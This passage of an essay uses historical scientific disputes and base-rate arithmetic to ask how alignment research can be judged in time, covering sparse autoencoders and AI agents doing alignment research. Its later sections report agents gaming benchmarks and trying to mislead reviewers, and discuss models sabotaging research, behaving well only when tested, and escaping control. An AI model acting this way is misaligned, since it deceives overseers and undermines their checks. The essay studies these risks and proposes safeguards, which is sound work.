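The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci observed that his colleagues were still debating the question decades after Laudan. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes newer proposals that focus on how people inquire. One treats pseudoscience as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Another focuses on intellectual virtues and vices.

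Cioffi's complaint that Freud claimed to have tested what he had not is close to these proposals. In his essay for Butterflies and Wheels, Cioffi quotes a doctor who wrote around 1914 that to deny Freud's evidence about infantile sexual fantasies was to deny his "intellectual integrity". The doctor meant this as a defence, but it shows how little readers had to go on besides Freud's integrity. Freud wrote that nobody had found a way to convey in print the conviction that came from conducting an analysis.

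These proposals help an observer decide what to look for, but the observer still has to combine several weak signals. That requires some idea of how often rejected claims are right.

### Why famous vindications mislead

People who defend a rejected idea often cite Semmelweis and Wegener. Their stories show that a profession can be wrong for decades, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, an observer would need the base rate, the share of comparable rejected claims that turn out to be right.

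Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 2 per cent of rejected claims are right, and that some signal accompanies 60 per cent of the right claims and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rejected claims:

- 20 are right, and 12 of these show the signal
- 980 are wrong, and 98 of these show the signal

The chance that a claim showing the signal is right is therefore:

12 ÷ (12 + 98) ≈ 0.109, or about 11 per cent

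The signal is six times as common among right claims as among wrong ones, so it raises the chance that a claim is right from 2 per cent to 11. That could justify paying for an inexpensive test, but eight out of nine claims with the signal are still wrong. The result also depends heavily on the 2 per cent base rate, and nobody has measured the actual rate for disputed scientific claims.

| Share of rejected claims that are right | Chance that a claim showing the signal is right |
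|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% |
| 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 40% |

Several signals together can be much stronger than one. With the 2 per cent base rate, two independent signals of this strength raise the chance to 42 per cent, and three raise it to 82 per cent. But the grid counts the ulcer trials as both intervention tests and novel predictions, and treating those as two independent signals would exaggerate the trials' weight.

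Histories of science make a signal look more reliable than it is because they mostly record the claims that turned out to be right. Suppose historians write about all 12 right claims that showed the signal but only 2 of the 98 wrong ones. Their readers would find that 86 per cent of such claims (12 of 14) were right. The grid has the same selection bias. It includes the claims about handwashing, drift and neural networks, which most specialists rejected or ignored for decades and which were later vindicated, but it includes no claim that specialists rejected for decades and were right to reject.

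Selection bias matters most for persecution, which has one right score and no wrong ones. Semmelweis lost his post, though according to *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* this was partly because his work got caught up in a fight over academic freedom at the medical school. If people with wrong ideas meet hostility as often as people with right ones, the chance that a persecuted person is right stays at 2 per cent.

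Retelling also makes the evidence seem clearer than it was. The essay series Sacred Bovines objects to calling Semmelweis's evidence "unequivocal", because the word makes a better hero story but misrepresents the science of the time. In Boston, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes had also traced childbed fever to doctors' hands, but he allowed that bad air might play a part.

### How a sceptic would rescore the grid

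Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Anyone who scores these disputes today knows who won, and may unconsciously mark the winners' evidence as strong. A sceptic could reasonably replace ten of the 18 right scores in the top six rows with dashes.

Four of the ten concern childbed fever. The figures came mainly from one hospital, and the fall in deaths might have been due to chance. Kadar and Croft quote a letter of December 1849 by Heinrich Schwartz, an assistant at the maternity hospital in Kiel. The results impressed him, but he wrote that one could say with certainty only that the improvement had followed the washing, not that the washing had caused it. The agreement between Semmelweis and Holmes is also less impressive if both allowed for other causes.

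The sceptic would withdraw continental drift's score for independent convergence. Oreskes argued in 1988 that the evidence of the 1920s consisted of similarities between rocks, fossils and coastlines, which depended on the observer's judgement.

The remaining five withdrawals come from four disputes. Freud had given up at least one theory, so his treatment of counterexamples was mixed. Heron's feud with the Mendelians makes him a doubtful example of a sympathetic insider. Rosenblatt had listed his machine's problems without solving them, and his theorem did not show that networks would ever do anything useful. At the end of 1903, Lummer's account of N-rays was one report among many, and several of the others confirmed Blondlot's account.

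| Signal | Right / wrong, first scoring | Right / wrong, sceptic's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention tests | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Novel predictions | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Independent convergence | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Treatment of counterexamples | 4 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Raw data that survive inspection | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Criticism from sympathetic insiders | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The eight remaining right scores come from two disputes, five from ulcers and three from feeblemindedness. The ulcer scores reflect what an observer could see in 1993, only a year before most specialists agreed, so those signals were hardly early. On the sceptic's scoring, feeblemindedness is therefore the only dispute in the grid where signals pointed the right way well before the field settled the question.

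Allen collected criticisms of eugenics from the period partly to show that people could see its faults at the time, and the attacks published in 1913 and 1914 prove that some did. But his collection cannot show how easily an observer in 1920 would have picked out those critics from the many experts who disagreed with them.

The sceptic goes too far in at least two places. Besides failing to see N-rays, Lummer reproduced many of the effects without any source of rays, and other physicists could repeat this in a dark room. Chance also can't easily explain why the gap between the Vienna clinics closed. Even with those scores restored, far fewer than 18 remain. A fairer test would use obscure disputes, scored by people who don't know how they ended.

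### Signals that worked for sound and unsound claims

A useful signal should support true claims and count against false ones. By the dates in the grid, intervention tests and independent convergence had both supported handwashing and the ulcer bacterium, and convergence had also supported drift, but neither had exposed a false claim. Wood showed that an intervention can expose one when he removed the prism, but he did so nine months after the observer's date.

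Checking whether raw data survived a critic's inspection helped identify both sound and unsound experts. The figures from Vienna and the ulcer trials held up, while the American pedigrees and the sightings of N-rays did not. Even the Paris editorial against Semmelweis disputed the cause of the fall in deaths, not the number of deaths. How experts treated counterexamples also helped identify both groups, except in Semmelweis's case. On the sceptic's scoring, both signals still support one true claim and count against one false one.

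Novel predictions are strong evidence of sound expertise once they succeed, but early on they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Credentials, endorsement by colleagues, institutional growth and confidence were poor signals, though we can't tell from these cases how well those signals work in ordinary disputes, most of which never become famous.

Most of the better signals require some expertise to read. Only someone who knows the rival theories can tell whether a prediction is novel. An observer had to trace where Punnett and East had each found their data to see that they were not independent of Goddard. Judging an answer to a counterexample usually requires knowing what else might explain the counterexample. Lummer's explanation of N-rays, for example, depended on how the eye works in the dark.

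Inspection of raw data is partly an exception, because an outsider can find out whether an expert lets a hostile critic see the records, whether the critic names specific errors, and whether the expert answers them. An outsider can also recognise some errors without training, such as the contradictions Heron found in the American tables.

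## What the cases suggest about judging alignment research in time

Alignment research is a young science. Researchers can measure how often current models lie or flatter their users, but they disagree about what the results imply for much more capable systems, which nobody can test yet.

### Research that works and research that people agree about

Researchers may call a result good because it worked, as when patients recover after taking a drug, or because they agree that it will probably be useful. Biologists can admire a colleague's map of the signals between cells years before anyone knows whether blocking those signals treats a disease. Alignment research on highly capable systems has only the second kind of support. A method may make a current model more honest, but researchers can still only predict how useful it will be for later models.

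Alignment researchers gain standing when respected colleagues approve of their work, and their own approval then carries more weight, much as Google's original ranking gave more weight to links from popular pages. Relying on standing in this way is reasonable when there is no better feedback, but it favours people who joined early and ideas that are already popular. An unknown engineer could prove that heavier-than-air flight was possible by building a machine that flew, whereas an unknown alignment theorist has to persuade people. By Goldman's arithmetic, agreement from colleagues who simply follow a leading figure also adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

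Some researchers object that people can settle questions by argument, without deference. If several people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads, they will agree on 1,541, because anyone who gets a different answer can check the working. On this view, when a field relies heavily on reputation, its researchers have stopped thinking hard enough about the problem.

The objection is right about arithmetic, but an argument shows only what follows from its assumptions. Punnett's formula was correct, but he wrongly assumed that feeblemindedness was a recessive trait. Arguments about future AI systems also start from assumptions about those systems, many of which nobody can check yet.

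### Work that experiments can check

A more hopeful account divides alignment research by how people can check it. Experiments can test a claim that a training method reduces flattery, and proofs can establish some mathematical claims. The rest is conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for, criticising plans that nobody can try out yet, and judging from mixed evidence whether a system is safe enough. People can check this work only by thinking and arguing, and the long disagreements in philosophy suggest that they are not very good at checking claims that way. Supporters of this account are fairly optimistic about handing the testable work to AI systems, which could then run many experiments on better ways to check the conceptual work.

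Critics reply that experiments depend on conceptual judgements too. Suppose two laboratories measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, and one gets 1 millisecond while the other gets 10. Each can repeat its own result. They can explain the difference only when somebody realises that the first laboratory instead measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells.

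Defenders of the division answer that once somebody has suggested drift, another experiment can test for it. That works for errors somebody has noticed. Researchers can look for a flaw that an AI system reports in a paper, but they have no comparable way to check its report that nothing important is missing. The division is therefore a good guide to what to automate first, but somebody still has to ask whether each experiment measured the right thing.

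Other researchers deny that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic", Kuhn's stage before a field has a shared model of good work. They say that Kuhn's theory has little support beyond his own case studies, and that the Apollo programme is a better comparison. In their view, alignment researchers agree on the goal, an AI system that is good for humanity, and are unsure only how to reach it.

People who share an aim may still lack a shared test, however. Obstetricians in 1848 agreed that fewer women should die, but not about what the Vienna figures showed. The Apollo engineers had more than a shared aim, since they could test their rockets without a crew before sending anyone to the Moon. The critics of the term "pre-paradigmatic" make a better point about what follows from Kuhn's theory. Kuhn's schools win over their rivals by solving shared problems, so researchers may gain more from working on such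 problems, as the winners of the ImageNet contest did, than from explaining their frameworks to one another.

### How much time there may be

The five slow disputes took between 28 and 80 years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about seventeen months after October 2026, and the N-ray dispute lasted roughly that long. If such systems are decades away, as slower forecasts suggest, there would be time for a dispute as long as the one over ulcers, and perhaps a much longer one. On the faster schedule, researchers could settle a dispute in time only if they already had a decisive test that both sides accepted. A recent argument in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, shows how quickly alignment researchers can sort good claims from bad when they have at least part of such a test.

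### The promise of sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because the same number may be high for several unrelated topics. Many researchers suspect that a model stores more concepts than the list has numbers by representing each concept as its own direction, a pattern across the whole list.

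A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to find those directions. It rebuilds the activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each z says how strongly that direction is present in a particular text. "Sparse" means that nearly all the z values are zero. In the simplest version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

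squared error in rebuilding x + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises using many directions at once. Researchers hope the few directions left active for each text will correspond to concepts the model uses.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early successes of sparse autoencoders. In 2023 two groups applied the method to small language models and found directions that responded to DNA sequences or legal language. Others soon scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among the leading models. But nobody knew a language model's true concepts, so nobody could check the directions against them directly.

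### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They had put much effort into the method themselves. They reasoned that if it was going to help with ambitious goals later, such as detecting a deceptive model, it should already let researchers do something new.

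The team chose the task of recognising harmful requests, including those wrapped in a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training. The comparison method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives a yes or no. It learns the weights from labelled examples. The team trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request for synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

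The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used only one of the autoencoder's directions could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 directions, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

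The autoencoder did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Smith and colleagues decided to give the method lower priority, though they expected to keep using it. They also suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion across many datasets and found that simpler methods could detect the same kind of accidental differences. Some of them had published a more favourable account a few months earlier, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they reported that their results were now "substantially more negative". Few of the historical experts corrected themselves so quickly. However, the agreement between their study and Google DeepMind's was only partly independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel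 Nanda worked on both.

### Whether probing was a fair test

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what the DeepMind results showed. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes. He thought the experiment tested a different claim, that a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few concepts. He thought the results counted more against interpretability in general than against sparse autoencoders.

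His objection has force, because a probe learns from labels which direction to look for and an autoencoder does not. The DeepMind researchers replied that the probing result was only one reason they had changed their minds. Several other practical tests had failed, the autoencoders had known defects, and the few successes seemed narrow. They argued that if the method was a great advance, good uses for it should have been easier to find.

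Marks preferred tests in which a person inspects the directions and removes unwanted ones. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed someone's profession, without examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words worked well on the same task, and said this lowered his confidence in the approach. He also accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's workings had good reason to be disappointed. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on most of the evidence and disagreed mainly about which hopes it had weakened.

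### Random directions and unreliable benchmarks

In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders could rebuild artificial activations fairly well without finding most of the directions they were made from. The researchers made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 directions they had chosen themselves. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers think is true of real models, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent.

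The team then trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding one part of each at or near random values. These scored almost as well as normal autoencoders on the usual tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a person or model could interpret the directions and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. The experiment resembles Wood's removal of the prism at Nancy but is less decisive, because the rest of each autoencoder still learned from the data and could have made up for the random part.

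Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed that the tests were partly to blame. He audited the field's standard collection of benchmarks and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, scores on those two fell as training continued, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. When he compared four similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart, and four of those seven measured only how well the autoencoder rebuilt its input. The random starting point often determined which design scored best. Some published improvements may therefore have been noise, and the near-tie that Korznikov and colleagues found may partly reflect tests that could not detect real differences.

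### Where the dispute stood in 2026

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a broader change in the team's strategy, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on related practical tasks. Nanda told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

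*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding networks completely and cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how they work. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that researchers who judge everything by a practical score may improve the score without understanding the model. This risk is real, and Chanin's audit gives examples of scores that moved the wrong way. But sparse autoencoders looked promising for two years partly because few people had compared them with simple alternatives on practical tasks.

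By October 2026 researchers were still refining and applying sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites uses in document search, linguistics and controlling how models follow instructions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes an alternative because autoencoders find inconsistent sets of directions across training runs. It also notes that it is still unclear when autoencoders recover the true directions.

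Sparse autoencoders help people explore a model and form hypotheses, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that current versions reveal the concepts a model really uses. The field will probably accept the first claim and reject the second. A leading team changed direction about two years after the first promising results. The most useful signals from the historical comparison were criticism from insiders who had invested in the method, data that others could inspect, and comparisons with simple alternatives. Credentials and the number of papers would have favoured the method throughout.

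The speed is encouraging, but the researchers' subject was unusually easy to test. They could run the same model repeatedly, compare the method with an alternative that needed few resources, and build artificial data with known answers. None of those tests could show whether a future system would be safe.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems now do some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method could use one graphics processor for about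 half an hour.

Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product of the two shares. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 20 per cent overall, and one that closed 50 per cent on the first and none on the second would score zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

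The agents never saw the test questions and did not know a further benchmark existed. On that hidden benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, used to provoke it. Like the secret answers in the ImageNet contest, these checks are good safeguards against methods that improve only the scores the agents were trying to raise.

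For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, and suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine.

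A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The real number of cheating attempts could be higher, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the cheating. If it has the same blind spots in each role, its reviews are weaker evidence than they appear.

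The agents also tended to agree with one another. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. The five agents shared a model, a reading list and a forum, so they were more like students of one founder than independent laboratories.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This trial is closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one. But Petri both guided the search and measured its success, and it covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

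Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, though they published their code and benchmarks. Their study is good evidence that AI systems can reduce faults that people have already identified and learned to measure. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, or whether the systems can find dangers that no benchmark measures. They also did not test open-ended research, in which a researcher must decide what question to ask and what would count as an answer.

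*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automation could fail on that harder work. An AI system might sabotage the research, or people and AI systems might fail to find a solution and know they had failed. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, in which the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. This could happen even if no AI system had bad intentions. Davenport's field workers similarly produced pedigrees that looked like strong evidence, and as far as anyone knows, they did not set out to deceive him.

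### Where the historical comparison breaks down

The subject of each historical dispute stayed much the same while people argued. The bacteria that Pasteur identified in 1879 caused the disease that Semmelweis had fought in 1847. But AI models change from one year to the next, so a thoroughly tested method may fail on a later model. A more capable model might, for example, recognise a safety test and behave well only while the test lasts. In their trials on more capable models, Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by rejecting methods that made a model more aware of being tested. A method's success on a model 4.7 times larger is useful evidence, but it is weak evidence of how the method would work on a model with abilities that no current system has.

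Fields also survived their earlier mistakes and could correct them, although too late for the women who died in Vienna and the people whom American states sterilised. If a highly capable AI system escaped human control, people might not get a second attempt. Making AI more capable is easier in this respect, because researchers can usually see a failure and try again. For alignment, identifying the sound experts late may be worth much less than it was for medicine, and a cautious decision before the evidence is complete may be worth more.

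AI systems that do research may also differ from human researchers in how they learn. Freud and Davenport wanted to convince people, but nobody had trained them on millions of examples of what people find convincing. If developers reward an AI system when human judges approve of its research, the system may learn to produce work that looks good to those judges. On easy problems, where judges can recognise good work, this amounts to learning to do good work, but on hard problems it may not. Goldman's hope that laypeople could learn something from how well each side argues would then be even weaker, because a fluent answer to every objection would mainly show that the system had learned to convince its judges.

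The comparison may be too gloomy in other ways. Alignment researchers can copy a model exactly, rerun an experiment overnight and change one part at a time, which Wegener and Freud could not do. AI systems could also help find errors. These advantages would shorten disputes about current models but help less with disputes about future ones.

### Remedies that people could arrange

Several things that ended the historical disputes could be part of alignment research from the start, and blind tests are the most straightforward. Wood had to remove the prism in secret, but a laboratory can routinely keep test questions from the researchers, as Chen and colleagues did, and hide from reviewers which results came from the favoured method. The test would be more convincing if outsiders chose the hidden questions.

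Planted errors would measure how well reviewers work. Suppose that a laboratory hides 20 errors in a set of AI-written papers, and reviewers find 15 of them, or 75 per cent. They also find 30 errors that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, the estimated number of real errors is:

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40, so about 10 remain

If the real errors are only half as easy to spot, the estimate changes to:

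30 ÷ 0.375 = 80, so about 50 remain

The second figure shows the method's weakness. People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and the most dangerous errors may be of another kind. A poor result would still be a clear warning that the reviewers were not ready to approve the research.

Nobody in the United States had to answer Heron's critique of the pedigrees. Funders of alignment research could pay critics for each serious error they find and require the researchers to reply publicly. Cost is an obstacle, since Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour. But the low cost of producing research with agents also leaves more money for checking it. A project that spends $4,000 to run agents for 1,000 hours could hire a human critic for almost 27 hours with another $4,000.

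Critics also need access to data. Open models and code let Chanin audit other people's benchmarks and let Korznikov and colleagues test standard methods against random ones. Companies have reasons, including security, to keep some records private, but they could let outside inspectors see the full logs of an AI researcher's failed and successful attempts. Inspectors need to see the failures to judge how much luck contributed to the best result.

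Rivals could also agree on a test before they know the result, as the ImageNet teams did. Two researchers who disagree about a danger would choose an experiment whose outcome they predict differently, say in advance which result would change their minds, and let a team from both sides run it. This would not work for every dispute, but it would quickly show which ones have no test that both sides accept.

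Other historical remedies are much harder to arrange. Nobody can plan a discovery like Pasteur's. It is also hard for AI researchers to reach the same result independently when most of them, human or artificial, learn from the same papers and work with similar models. Companies could at least have models from different developers check one another. No developer can watch how a highly capable system behaves over many years of real use before deciding whether to release it.
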